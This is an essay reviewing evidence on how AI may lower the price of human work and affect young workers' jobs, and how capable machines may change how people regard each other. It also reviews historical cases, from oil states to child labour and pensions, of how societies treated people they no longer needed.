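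Horton and colleagues find it hard to imagine that AI will not lower the average price of art, especially if cheap work saturates the market. They compare AI to photography, which took away much of the portrait painters' trade without ending painting. Painters turned to styles such as Impressionism, partly because a camera could record a likeness. That was good for painting, but it would have been little comfort to portraitists who lost their income.

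People may keep making things as a hobby after the price of their work has collapsed. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, 87.5% of the designers at least moderately enjoyed designing their game, and 81% would pay to have it posted on a website for other participants. Those who first watched the AI design a game made more creative games but took slightly less pride in them. National income counts the games and the wages but not the satisfaction of making the games, so it would not record what the designers had lost.

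### How much work could a premium support?

If the bookkeeper needs $20 an hour and a chip does the same work for $2, clients must pay ten times as much to keep her. In Horton and colleagues' sixth experiment, labeling a painting as AI-made cut participants' estimate of its value by 62%. If clients discounted AI bookkeeping that steeply, they would pay a human up to about $5.26 an hour. With a 6.2% discount, they would pay only about $2.13. The comparison is loose, because the experiment was about art and collected ratings rather than payments, but it shows that people could prefer human work and still pay far too little for a living wage.

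Some people could earn much more than that. Fans of a singer want that particular singer, and more chips can't supply her. But an audience can follow only so many singers, and a few of them earn most of the money in such markets.

A more hopeful argument is that if machines made food, clothes and software almost free, people might spend most of their money on concerts, restaurants and nursing. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol observed that a Beethoven string quartet takes as many players as it did in Beethoven's day, yet the players earn far more. However, musicians' pay rose largely because orchestras had to compete with other employers whose workers were becoming more productive. If machines did that other work, that competition would disappear, and only the audience's wish to hear human players would hold up musicians' pay.

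Many buyers would have to share that wish and spend heavily on it. Suppose a fifth of all spending went on things that buyers wanted only if people had made them, and three-quarters of that money went to wages. Labour would then receive 15% of income, compared with more than half in most rich countries today. This could be enough for everyone to live well in a much richer economy, but the jobs would depend on the tastes of those with money to spend. If most income went to the owners of chips, many people might work as their cooks, tutors and entertainers. Companies that sold mainly to each other, as Drago and Laine imagine, would have little reason to care whether a person had done the work.

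### Jobs in 2026

Human labour has kept its price so far. The share of American workers who say they use AI on the job doubled to 40% between 2023 and 2025, according to figures that Conlon and Schwardmann cite, but using AI on the job does not mean handing the job over to it. IO+'s *AI's real labor impact* (2026) reports an Anthropic study which found that AI could in theory do 94% of the work in computing and mathematical occupations, while its observed use covered 33%.

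The clearest sign of trouble is in the employment of young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell 16% in relative terms in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The gap had grown to 19% in their August 2026 update, according to The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds*. Young people's employment had fallen by about 11% in the more exposed jobs and grown by 10% in the others.

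Employers mostly hired fewer young people and did not cut their pay, although the models might lead one to expect falling wages. Firms rarely cut salaries openly, and wage statistics don't include a junior analyst who is never hired.

The gap is better established than its cause. Newsit's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek report on the update, says the researchers do not claim to have proved that AI is responsible. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI was widespread. But interest rates, remote work and changes in the technology industry don't fully explain the gap, and it is largest where firms use AI to automate work rather than assist workers.

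Other countries show a similar pattern. IBTimes UK's *AI Job Shock Hits Young Workers First* reports that South Korea had 285,000 fewer workers aged 15 to 29 in June 2026 than four years earlier, and that industries highly exposed to AI accounted for 94% of the loss. The number of young Koreans has also been shrinking, so AI can't account for the whole loss. The article also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that US call-centre employment was 39% below its historical trend. Customer support is one of Restrepo's examples of supplementary work, which machines might leave to people. If AI caused much of the shortfall, workers have little protection just because the economy can grow without more of the service they provide.

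There is also good evidence against broad displacement. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examined US survey data for June, July and August 2026. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including those who wanted a job but were not looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either. The Anthropic study found no systematic rise in unemployment among exposed workers, though it found that 22- to 25-year-olds had become about 14% less likely to find work in exposed occupations.

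These findings are consistent if young people who cannot get one kind of job are taking another. A graduate who hoped to write software and now manages a restaurant counts as a loss in the payroll study and as employed in the unemployment figures. She may be seriously disappointed, but employers still need her. We cannot tell from these statistics whether they would still need her if machines could manage the restaurant too.

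### The price of work and the worth of a worker

A fall in the price of work need not lower respect for the person who does it. In Horton and colleagues' fourth experiment, people rated a painting labeled as human-made as more creative if they had just seen one labeled as AI-made. The average rating rose from 4.62 to 4.85, but their estimate of the painting's price hardly changed. People's respect for a job often doesn't match its pay either. Many admire hospice nurses more than bond traders, who earn far more.

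Respecting someone's skill is also different from caring about her as a person. None of these experiments measured that care, because the participants judged pictures, games and texts. Whether living with capable machines changes how people see each other is a separate question for psychologists.

Restrepo ends with a related loss, the sense work has given people that they would be missed. If half of us stopped working today, he writes, the economy would collapse, but in his model output would hardly fall. That follows from his assumptions, but people are also missed for reasons other than their output, as the retired bus driver, whose output is already zero, would be by her daughter.

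## Whether capable machines change how people regard each other

Psychologists have found some evidence that dealing with capable machines can lead people to treat each other more like machines, and some that it can make people feel they have more in common with each other. For example, a customer might talk to a friendly chatbot, then ask for a human and reach a woman in the company's call centre. If the chatbot seemed to understand him, he may no longer see much difference between people and machines, and may treat her as another piece of the company's equipment. But hearing a real person might instead remind him how much he has in common with a stranger.

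### Assimilation and contrast

When people compare two things, their judgements of them can move closer together, which psychologists call *assimilation*, or further apart, which they call *contrast*. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, give an example from sport. People who compared themselves with the racing driver Niki Lauda afterwards rated themselves as more athletic, while those who compared themselves with the basketball player Michael Jordan rated themselves as less athletic. Lauda seemed close enough to an ordinary person for people to see some of his fitness in themselves, whereas Jordan was so exceptional that people treated him as a standard they didn't meet.

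Kim and McGill expected a machine that seems to have feelings to have the same effect as Lauda. People would begin to count it as partly human but still credit it with much less of a mind than a person has, so including it would lower their idea of what human beings in general are like. That would be a mild form of *dehumanization*, which means seeing a person as having less of a human mind or less human worth than others. People can dehumanize others without disliking them.

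### The dancing robot

In the first of five main experiments, 195 people recruited online watched a short video of Atlas, a two-legged robot. One group saw it dance and the other saw it do parkour, and everyone read that its purpose was search and rescue. They then said how much they would support a company replacing factory workers' meals with shakes, housing its workers in tiny capsule rooms, or making warehouse staff wear wristbands that track and time every movement.

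Average support was 3.04 on a seven-point scale after the dancing video and 2.64 after the parkour video, so both groups opposed the measures on average. The two averages were 0.38 standard deviations apart (*d* = 0.38). If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had watched the dancing would be more supportive about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the videos made no difference.

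The dancing made participants see more of a mind in the robot, but hardly anyone thought it could feel. On a seven-point scale, their average rating of its capacity for feeling rose only from 1.45 to 1.76. The video may have made participants more willing to see workers treated badly, but their general attitude to human beings was about the same in both groups.

### X-ray vision

Perhaps the dancing robot was so impressive that it made people look second-rate. That explanation is close to what Tristan Harris fears, and it implies that people will think less of each other as machines get better. Kim and McGill designed their second experiment partly to test it. They showed the same two videos to 451 people and told some of them that the robot could also see in infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays. If people lose standing when a machine outclasses them, the more powerful robot should have lowered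 their standing further.

The opposite happened. Participants rated people in general on eight statements, such as that a person "would be mechanical and cold, like a robot", with higher scores meaning more dehumanization. When the robot had ordinary powers, the score was 3.32 after the dancing and 2.99 after the parkour. When it had the extra powers, the score was 2.83 after the dancing and 3.16 after the parkour. So participants who saw the robot dance rated people as more human if they had also read about its X-ray vision. Apparently the robot now seemed too strange to count as partly human, so participants contrasted people with it instead of seeing them as similar to it.

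This result is evidence against the simplest version of the worry. It also gives some reason to doubt Shannon Vallor's view that the word "superhuman" makes people look small, since a robot with plainly superhuman powers had no such effect here. But X-ray vision isn't an ability people take pride in or earn a living by, and the experiment didn't test a machine that is better than people at familiar work, such as writing legal briefs. Because every participant saw a robot, we also can't tell whether the powerful dancing robot raised their opinion of people or only failed to lower it.

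### Machines that seem to feel

The third experiment described AI closer to the kind that might replace professionals. Its 651 participants each read about one of three invented medical programs: a therapist that responded to subtle emotions, a diagnostician that analysed scans and conversations with doctors, or a simple tool that summarized questionnaires. Those who read about the therapist dehumanized people the most, with an average score of 3.12. The diagnostician and questionnaire groups averaged 2.92 and 2.86, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

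Psychologists often divide the mind into *agency*, the capacity to think, plan and act on purpose, and *experience*, the capacity to feel. Participants credited the diagnostician with more agency than the questionnaire tool but no more experience, and the diagnostician did not affect how they saw people. They saw the therapist as having more of both. The therapist mainly made people in general seem colder and more mechanical, and had little effect on how rational or self-controlled people seemed.

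If this is right, a program that takes over a radiologist's work reduces people's regard for each other less than one that asks them how they are feeling. People could then lose economic importance without losing each other's regard, or the reverse. A society might automate nearly all its work with machines that seem to feel nothing, and its members might see each other much as before. In a society that kept most of its jobs, people's regard for each other might still fall because everyone talked to affectionate chatbots.

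### Choices with money at stake

Harsh opinions about an invented factory have no consequences, so Kim and McGill also offered people real choices. In the fourth experiment, 280 people read an article about AI. One version described systems that could "feel" people's emotions and respond with great empathy, and the other described systems that could only imitate empathy. Participants then rated AI and a random stranger on a scale from 0, an object with no intelligence, to 100, a mature human being. Those who had read about AI's empathy gave AI 41 and the stranger 78, while the others gave AI 27 and the stranger 83. The gap was therefore about 20 points narrower in the first group, with 14 points due to AI's higher score and 6 to the stranger's lower one.

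Next, everyone read about harsh working conditions in Amazon's warehouses. They then chose either an Amazon or a Costco gift card as their prize if they won a $25 draw. Of those who had read about empathetic AI, 65% chose Amazon, compared with 52% of the others.

In the fifth experiment, 331 participants read about a company's virtual assistant. Some read that it adapted its tone to customers' emotional needs, and others read that it summarized customers' details for the human staff. Participants could then donate a 25-cent bonus to a fund for the mental health of customer service workers. Of those who read about the assistant that adapted its tone, 37% donated, compared with 50% of those who read about the one that wrote summaries.

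Both choices have other possible explanations. A person who has just read that AI is astonishing may feel warmer towards technology companies such as Amazon. An assistant that soothes angry customers could make the staff's work look less stressful, and a fund for their mental health less urgent. Kim and McGill measured how much of the effect passed through the chain their theory describes, in which AI seems more human, people therefore seem less human, and participants then care less how companies treat them. This chain accounted for 0.04 of a total effect of 0.51 in the gift-card experiment, and 0.03 of 0.54 in the donation experiment. These comparisons are rough, but they suggest that most of the effect arose in some other way.

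A supplementary experiment partly avoids the problem. People gave less to a humanitarian charity after seeing an AI agent with a humanlike appearance than after seeing one without. Adding humanlike features to an ordinary product had no such effect. It is harder to see why an AI's humanlike appearance would make humanitarian aid seem less necessary.

Kim and McGill registered all five experiments in advance, and the results fitted their theory each time, so chance is a weaker objection than it would be to a single result. The gift-card experiment alone would not be convincing, because a gap as large as the one it found would turn up about once in 28 attempts even if AI's empathy had no effect.

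In their theory, assimilation makes people think less of each other only because they see less of a mind in machines than in humans. If people came to believe that a machine had as rich a mind as their own, likening someone to it would no longer have this effect. Kim and McGill add that very humanlike robots might threaten people's sense of being special and so lead them to stress each other's humanity. Dehumanization could therefore be worst while machines seem to have some mental capacities, but fewer than people.

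### Robots as a common outsider

Kim and McGill compared one kind of machine with another. In *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) mostly compared thinking about robots with not thinking about them. They expected robots to bring people together. People tend to favour members of their own group, which can be as small as a family or as large as the species. A Muslim and a Christian both have mothers and get hungry, and a robot does not, so the differences between the two people may look smaller when they are compared with a robot. *Panhumanism* is a feeling of closeness to all human beings as one group.

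"Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?" reports six studies with 3,312 participants. The first found that people who were more anxious about robots were less prejudiced against other groups. This is weak evidence, partly because the researchers rescored each person's answers as distances from her own average. Someone who scores above her average on worry about robots must score below it on something else, so the adjustment can create a negative relationship by itself.

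In the second study, an experiment, 323 participants read either "Robots: Here to Stay?", an article about robots taking human jobs, or "Robots: Just a Fad?", which said that robots would never do most of those jobs. The researchers then asked whether participants would refuse to live near people of another race, people of another religion, immigrants or gay people. Readers of "Here to Stay?" rejected an average of 0.38 of a group, out of four, compared with 0.59 for readers of "Just a Fad?". The effects on prejudice were about *d* = 0.2, which means that a randomly chosen reader of "Here to Stay?" would be less prejudiced than a randomly chosen reader of "Just a Fad?" about 56% of the time. There was no neutral article, so it is also possible that reading "Just a Fad?" made people *more* prejudiced.

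In the third study, 599 people rated members of similar groups as a possible surgeon, military commander or spouse for their child, among other roles. Some also rated "an advanced humanoid robot" for the same roles, and they rated the human groups nearly eight points higher on a 100-point scale than the other participants did. This looks like a contrast effect, since almost any person may seem a comfortable choice compared with a robot. It fits Kim and McGill's finding that people seem more human when the machine is clearly different from them.

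In the fourth study, 729 people acted as treasurer of an imaginary community and divided bonuses among its workers. An equal split would have given each worker $100. When all the workers were human, participants gave Black workers an average of $4.67 less than White workers. When some of the workers were robots, the gap fell to $1.29. The gap between White and Asian workers also fell, but that drop could easily be due to chance.

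The last two studies tested whether panhumanism explained the effect. In one, people wrote a few sentences about the growing robot workforce, an anxious moment or their breakfast. Those who wrote about robots then counted one more group out of twelve as belonging with them than the others did, but they were no less prejudiced. Jackson and colleagues suspect that chance or a distracting task explains why prejudice was no lower. In the other study, people who had read about robots rated outsiders more highly. However, the instructions told them to consider how they might feel about other humans if robots became more common, so some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

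Pooling their studies, Jackson and colleagues estimate the effect at *d* = 0.26. But they found the opposite in data from 37 countries, where prejudice had increased more in the countries that automated fastest over 42 years. Rising unemployment explained part of the link. They suggest that robots unite people who see them as a rival group, as they might see humanoids in a factory. A self-checkout machine looks like ordinary equipment, so a cashier who loses her job may not realize that automation was responsible and may blame immigrants instead. Much of the AI that could replace office workers is software that they never see, so it may be more like the checkout machine.

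### Could both findings be true?

A person could come to think slightly less of everyone while also attaching less importance to the difference between their own group and others. In the imaginary community, a treasurer might pay Black and White workers equally because he has cut the pay of both groups and given the money to the robots. Less prejudice between groups therefore does not guarantee that people value each other more.

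The machines also differed in ways that matter to both theories. Jackson and colleagues mostly described robots as workers and said little about whether they could feel. Kim and McGill found dehumanization when the machine seemed emotional and its abilities seemed within human range. Thinking about robots as a separate group may well make people feel closer to one another, while getting used to a machine with apparent feelings has the opposite effect. A chatbot that does someone's job and also comforts her might have both effects.

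### When people feel threatened

Xu, Zhang and Yu (2024), in *Perceived Robot Threat Reduces Prosocial Tendencies*, disagree more directly with the hopeful view. They report eight studies in which people who felt more threatened by robots were less inclined to help others. In a 2012 survey of 26,751 Europeans, for example, those who felt more threatened were somewhat less supportive of humanitarian aid. The link remained after the researchers accounted for people's country, age, education and social class, but it could still have other causes, such as a generally gloomy outlook.

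Their experiments deal with that objection better. In one, 270 people watched robots either performing well at tasks such as opening doors and carrying boxes, or failing badly. Those who saw the capable robots averaged 5.20 out of 7 on questions about the importance of helping others, compared with 5.44 for those who saw robots fail. In another experiment, 270 people wrote either about threats from robots or about robots assisting people. The researchers then asked whether they would help in everyday situations, such as giving a stranger directions when they were already late. Willingness averaged 4.86 after writing about threats and 5.11 after writing about assistance. Both differences are about 0.28 standard deviations.

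Anxiety about humanity's future explained the drop in helpfulness, but panhumanism did not. Xu, Zhang and Yu argue that a shared danger unites people only if they think that there are enough resources to deal with it and that everyone faces it equally. The threat from robots may meet neither condition, since robots make jobs scarcer and are likely to replace some workers long before others.

A later experiment with 400 participants used two news articles partly modelled on those of Jackson and colleagues. One described robots as a real threat to people's jobs, and the other called them a passing fad. The first article made people less helpful, mainly towards outsiders, whereas similar articles in the earlier experiment had made people more tolerant of outsiders.

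The results may differ for several reasons. Xu, Zhang and Yu recruited participants through a Chinese survey platform, so culture may matter, and their article emphasized the threat more strongly. The two teams also measured different things. Saying that you would accept an immigrant as a neighbour takes little effort, whereas helping a stranger takes time you may want for yourself. If people who feel threatened become more tolerant but less generous, the finance ministry's neglected town would gain little from their tolerance.

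People who feel threatened by robots may also want a more hierarchical society. *Perceived Robot Threat Enhances Preference for Hierarchy* reports three studies with 1,128 participants. People who read alarming news about robots felt less in control of their lives, and this increased their preference for hierarchy. The effect was weaker when society seemed orderly. People can prefer hierarchy without thinking that those at the bottom don't matter. Still, Drago and Laine look to democracy to protect people who are no longer needed, and frightened voters who want more hierarchy might not defend democracy very hard.

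### Moving the line

People can also protect their sense of being special by changing their idea of what makes someone human. Kim and McGill cite Santoro and Monin (2023), among others, as finding that people treat abilities AI lacks, such as emotion, as more fundamental to humanity than those it shares. On this view, a chess player who loses to a computer can decide that skill at chess isn't essential to being human.

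Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, tested the idea in three experiments with 920 Chinese participants. In the second, 350 people read either that systems such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, or that robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner still had very little. They then rated abilities on a scale from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans). Those who had read about the capable systems gave abilities such as planning, thought and communication an average of 4.85, compared with 5.27 in the other group. The two groups rated feelings and desires almost the same, at 6.12 and 6.19.

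The scale makes the result hard to interpret. Someone who has just learned that chatbots plan well might rate planning closer to the robots' end because robots now need it too, while still thinking it just as important in people. But the researchers also found that a sense that the boundary between humans and machines was blurring explained part of the effect. When they directly increased that sense in their third experiment, participants again rated agency closer to the robots' end.

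If people do change what they consider distinctively human in this way, the change should protect them from feeling worthless when machines outperform them at work. But it also makes their self-respect depend more on feeling, and Kim and McGill found that machines that seem to have feelings can lower people's regard for each other. A chatbot that seems to care would then threaten the trait people had come to rely on. Xu, Li and colleagues warn that the strategy may stop working if robots can fully imitate human characteristics, and that people might then become hostile to the technology.

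The change may also do political harm. People who think that judgement and planning are not especially human may be more willing to leave them to a machine, and might lose influence over decisions without feeling that they had lost anything important. None of the three experiments tested this, and the researchers call for work on how the change affects moral decisions and dehumanization.

### Workers who share their jobs with machines

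Xu, Zhang and Yu cite research by Yam and colleagues (2023) which found that more robots in a workplace made employees feel less secure in their jobs. Those who felt insecure were more likely to suffer burnout and to be rude to colleagues. Xu, Zhang and Yu also cite a study that linked seeing robots as a threat to treating people at work as objects. These findings suggest that machines could damage relations between workers well before they replace anyone. However, people who fear for their jobs may be short-tempered whatever the cause of the fear, so the findings may reflect job insecurity rather than anything particular to robots.

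Workers' views of themselves could move in either direction. Kim and McGill suggest that employees who work alongside very humanlike machines might start to see themselves as a kind of equipment and so become more willing to accept degrading conditions. They might equally keep believing in their own humanity more firmly than in other people's. Kim and McGill's experiments measured only how people saw others. In Conlon and Schwardmann's market, game designers who first watched an AI design a game took slightly less pride in their own, but this is only a small clue, since taking less pride in a game is far from thinking that you don't matter.

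A worker replaced by a machine may react differently again, because she has not only compared unfavorably with the machine but also lost income and daily company. She may judge herself by how her family and former employer treat her afterwards. If they still treat her with respect, she has less reason to conclude that her worth depended on the job.

### How much the experiments can support

Most of these effects lie between 0.2 and 0.4 standard deviations, and researchers usually measured them within minutes of people watching a video or reading an article. The effects might fade by the next morning. They might also build up in someone who talks to a warm chatbot every day for years, or that person might learn the chatbot's limits and find friends more interesting. The Vatican fears that children will carry habits from chatbots into their dealings with people, but that fear is about long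 exposure, which a two-minute video cannot reproduce.

Kim and McGill's participants also saw very little feeling in the machines, and even the invented therapist averaged only 2.13 out of 7 for experience. A chatbot that remembers a user's divorce and asks about her daughter could seem far more alive. We don't know whether it would lower people's regard for others further or make other people stand out more. Online volunteers may also guess the purpose of a study, and many of the results are only what people said they would do. The gift cards and donations are better evidence, but the donation was only 25 cents.

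The largest gap in the evidence is how people treat those who aren't needed. Kim and McGill asked about people in general or about factory workers, warehouse staff and call-centre operators, all of whom had jobs. Everyone in Jackson and colleagues' imaginary community had a job too. To test the worry about dispensability, researchers would have to compare how participants treat someone who is needed with how they treat someone who isn't, and see whether capable machines widen the difference.

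### A trial that could decide

Suppose researchers recruited 1,200 adults who rarely used AI and randomly assigned them to three groups for a year. One group would receive an assistant that spoke warmly and appeared to have feelings. Another would receive an equally capable assistant that had a plain manner and regularly reminded them that it was a machine. The third would agree to go without one. With 400 people in each group, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two groups.

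At the start and end of the year, every participant would divide a meaningful sum, perhaps $200, between herself and four real strangers. Two would live in her country and two abroad. In each pair, one would have a job and the other would be permanently unable to work. The researchers could also have each participant phone a human helpdesk about an ordinary problem, and ask raters who didn't know her group to judge how she treated the person who answered.

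If assimilation is stronger, people with the warm assistant should be less generous to all four strangers and ruder on the phone than people with the plain one. If panhumanism is stronger, both groups with assistants should give more to the foreigners than the group without. Fear of AI could produce the opposite result, so the researchers would also need to ask participants how anxious they were about humanity's future. If capable assistants lead people to regard others as dispensable, participants who have one should give less to the strangers who can't work, even if they give as much as before to those who can.

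Such a trial would be expensive, and some people in the group without an assistant would surely use one anyway. It would also take place in a society where most people still work and depend on each other's work, so a year of results couldn't show how people would treat their neighbours in a town where no employer had hired anyone for a generation.

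## How people have been treated when they were no longer needed

No experiment can run for a generation, but history includes groups that governments or employers stopped needing and others they never needed much. Of these cases, researchers have studied oil states most closely, and the intelligence curse argument relies on them. If how well governments treat their citizens depends on how much they need them, governments funded by oil should give citizens less say and worse services than other governments do.

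### Oil and democracy

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 to test whether people have less say in government when the state relies on oil. He compared each state's oil exports, as a share of its economy, with its score five years later on a democracy index from 0 to 10, allowing for its income, its earlier score, the size of its Muslim population and whether it belonged to the OECD. A state that relied on oil as heavily as Kuwait or Nigeria did in the 1990s scored about 1.5 points lower because of the oil. Exports of food and other crops had no such effect, perhaps because farming employs many people and sends less of its income to the state.

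Ross considered several explanations. A government with oil money can tax people lightly and buy their support, so they demand less from it. It can also pay for more police. A third explanation is that an economy may grow on oil without the educated, specialized workforce that presses for democracy elsewhere. This explanation is closest to what Drago and Laine fear from AI.

Oil states may also differ from other states in ways unrelated to oil, such as colonial history. Researchers can reduce this problem with *fixed effects*, a method that in effect compares each country with itself at other times. Ross mentions in a footnote that oil had no statistically significant effect when he used this method. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, relied on such comparisons, with data going back to 1800, and found no systematic sign of a resource curse.

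Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed those data and argued that studying the whole period together obscured a recent change. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Then governments took over the companies' assets or forced them to give better terms. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries became democratic at more than twice the oil producers' rate. Haber and Menaldo had also pointed out that most of 53 resource-reliant states became more democratic over time, but Andersen and Ross showed that states without oil had democratised much more.

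This timing supports the intelligence curse argument, because oil seems to have done harm only once the money reached the government. But researchers still disagree about whether oil harms democracy. *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* (O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent) found no robust long-run effect on any of three measures of democracy. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) cites an analysis that pooled 246 estimates from 29 studies and found a harmful effect, though Ross has taken a side in the debate he is reviewing. *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* (Schmoll and Swenson) reports no consensus that a curse exists, but substantial evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments survive.

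It is much less clear whether oil also weakens democracies. According to Ross's review, some studies found that it makes them more stable, some found no such benefit, and a few found that it helps rich democracies and harms poor ones. In Guyana, where ExxonMobil found huge offshore deposits in 2015, the government lost an election in 2020 and refused to leave office for five months. Swenson and Schmoll (2026), in *Ballots over Barrels*, interviewed politicians, diplomats and other observers, and blamed ethnic division, a winner-take-all political system and parties with little commitment to democracy, rather than oil. All three problems are older than the oil boom. Oil already supplies over 37% of the government's revenue, but the boom is only a few years old.

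Norway is the standard example of a country that escaped the resource curse. VoxEU's *Norway's wealth not just oil* attributes this largely to Norway having been a full democracy long before it found oil. Men had been able to vote since 1898 and women since 1913, and a national insurance scheme began in 1967, two years before drillers found the first big field. Voters could therefore decide what to do with the money. Today's rich democracies would enter an AI boom in a similar position, which is encouraging. But Norway has continued to depend on its people's work. Most adults there have jobs, and their taxes still pay for much of what the state does.

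### Schools and clinics in oil states

A state can deny people a vote and still look after them. *The Resource Curse Exorcised* (Smith, 2013) compares 17 countries that became rich in natural resources after 1950, nearly all through oil or gas, with others in the same regions that stayed poor in resources. Income per person rose by about 36% on average. Education levels also rose and infant mortality fell, mainly in the poorer countries, while progress towards democracy stalled.

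This doesn't fit Drago and Laine's expectation that an oil state will build a road to the port and neglect the school. The government needed people less, but it seems to have had so much more money that their services improved anyway. But Wigley (2017) argues that oil revenue weakens a government's incentive to improve children's health, and reports supporting evidence from 167 countries. *When Does Oil Harm Child Mortality?* (2021) suggests that the effect depends on how long leaders expect to stay in power. Dictators who don't expect to last long tend to spend the money on their supporters instead of on services for everyone.

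In Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners outnumber citizens and do most of the work. The citizens get free schooling, health care and often a secure government job. The foreigners have few political rights, and for decades many of them could not change jobs without their employer's permission. Citizenship has mattered far more to how people are treated than whether their work is needed. The Gulf's rulers can afford to be generous because there are so few citizens, and they may also fear what discontented citizens would do.

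### Soldiers and votes

Industrial-age armies needed large numbers of men, and campaigners in several countries argued that anyone the state could send to fight deserved a vote. Swedish reformers used the slogan "one man, one vote, one gun". Sweden introduced general conscription in 1901 and extended the vote to nearly all men in 1909. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, lowered the age to 19 for those who had served in the war, and took the vote from conscientious objectors for five years.

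Governments wanted recruits who were healthy and could read. When many British volunteers for the Boer War turned out to be unfit, an official committee investigated, and Parliament allowed councils to provide school meals in 1906. France, which Prussia had defeated in 1871, made primary schooling free in 1881 and compulsory in 1882. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage compared 20 countries over two centuries and found that governments taxed the rich far more heavily when fighting wars with mass armies. In the United States, the top rate of income tax rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. Supporters of such taxes argued that if poor men had to risk their lives, rich men should at least pay more tax.

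Military need can explain only part of this history. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without planning to send them to war. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that elites shared power because they feared revolution. Agustina Paglayan finds in *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (2021) that most states expanded primary schooling well before they became democratic, and she thinks rulers wanted obedient subjects more than skilled ones. Both accounts still attribute these changes to self-interest rather than kindness.

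Yet rulers mostly left these gains in place when they no longer needed mass armies. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, after campaigners pointed out that 18-year-olds were old enough to fight in Vietnam. The draft ended in 1973, but the voting age has stayed at 18. Rich countries now spend about a fifth of national income on pensions, health and other social programmes, more than they did when they had mass armies. Taxes on the rich did fall, and Scheve and Stasavage think this is partly because the wartime argument for them became less persuasive. But these states still needed nearly everyone as workers and taxpayers, so these cases show only what happened when states stopped needing mass armies.

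### Two groups that lost protection

About 180,000 Black men served in the Union army during the American Civil War, and their service strengthened the case for giving Black men the vote. From 1890 the southern states took the vote away through literacy tests, poll taxes and similar measures. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from 130,334 in 1896 to 1,342 in 1904. Southern landowners needed Black labour as much as ever, but the national government had stopped enforcing Black citizens' rights, and by the 1890s the Republican Party could win national elections without Black votes.

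The Scottish Highlands come closer to a case in which landowners no longer needed people for either fighting or work. Clan chiefs had kept many tenants on their land because they wanted fighting men. After the failed rising of 1745, the British government broke the clans' military power, and the chiefs increasingly treated their land as a source of rent. Chiefs on the coast still needed people to burn seaweed for kelp ash, which manufacturers used in soap and glass. In 1803 landowners supported a law that made emigration more expensive. When kelp prices collapsed in the 1820s, many of the same landowning families began to clear tenants off the land and pay for their passage to Canada.

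Many tenants shared a surname with their chief and thought of him as the head of a family, but this gave them little protection. Historians still argue about how much choice the landlords had, since some were bankrupt and parts of the Highlands could not feed everyone who lived there. The tenants became no more useful to their landlords, but their position improved after 1884, when many of them got the vote. They elected several members of Parliament the next year, and in 1886 a new law made it very hard to evict them.

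### The economically worthless child

American children are a clear case of people becoming more valued as they became less useful. In *Pricing the Priceless Child* (1985), the sociologist Viviana Zelizer describes how, between about 1870 and 1930, most of the economic value children had for their parents disappeared, while their emotional value grew greatly. According to the census, about 18% of American children aged 10 to 15 had jobs in 1900, and fewer than 5% did by 1930.

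Zelizer follows the change through the prices people put on children. In 1896 the parents of a two-year-old boy sued a railway company in Georgia over his death. They said he ran errands and amused the younger child, services worth $2 a month. The court decided he was too young to earn anything and awarded them only burial expenses. In 1979 a New York jury awarded $750,000 to the parents of a three-year-old who had died after treatment at a dental clinic, although he had no earnings either. Adoption changed similarly. In the 1870s, mothers paid "baby farmers" to take unwanted infants, and foster families often preferred boys old enough to work. By the 1930s some couples were paying $1,000 or more for a baby.

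Economic changes explain part of the decline in child labour. Adults' wages rose, machines replaced some of the work children had done, and schooling paid off better. Zelizer thinks a change in beliefs also mattered. Reformers came to regard childhood as sacred and were shocked that anyone would profit from children, while many employers and some working-class parents defended child labour as normal and even good for children.

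Family is a better explanation for the protection of children than the state's need for future workers, which a defender of the intelligence curse could point to. Children had parents who loved them, and those parents had wages and votes. The need for workers would explain the schools, but not the jury, which had no reason to think about the tax base. Protection was also weakest for children whose parents had the least power. When Congress restricted child labour in 1938, it left out much of the farm work done by Black and Mexican American children.

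### Old age and disability

Pensioners have lost most of their economic use, yet rich countries spend about 8% of national income on pensions. In the United States, 35% of people over 65 were poor in 1959, compared with about 10% now. Germany introduced the first national pension system in 1889 under Otto von Bismarck, partly to draw workers away from the socialists. The system has lasted long after that purpose disappeared, and old people now vote in such numbers that politicians rarely dare to cut their pensions.

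People who are no longer useful can still secure support through their votes, as veterans of the American Civil War did. Theda Skocpol reports in *Protecting Soldiers and Mothers* (1992) that by 1910 about 28% of American men aged 65 or over received a federal pension for service in that war. The army no longer needed them, but they were well organized and lived in states that decided elections, and many Americans felt that the country owed them something. Confederate veterans, who had fought on the losing side, received nothing from the federal government.

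Pensioners also benefit because most voters expect to become old. People born with severe disabilities can't point to past work or to a future that most voters expect to share, and democracies treated them badly for much of the twentieth century. American states sterilized more than 60,000 people, many of them in institutions, and the Supreme Court approved the practice in 1927. Sweden, a generous welfare state, legally sterilized a similar number, many of whom had little choice.

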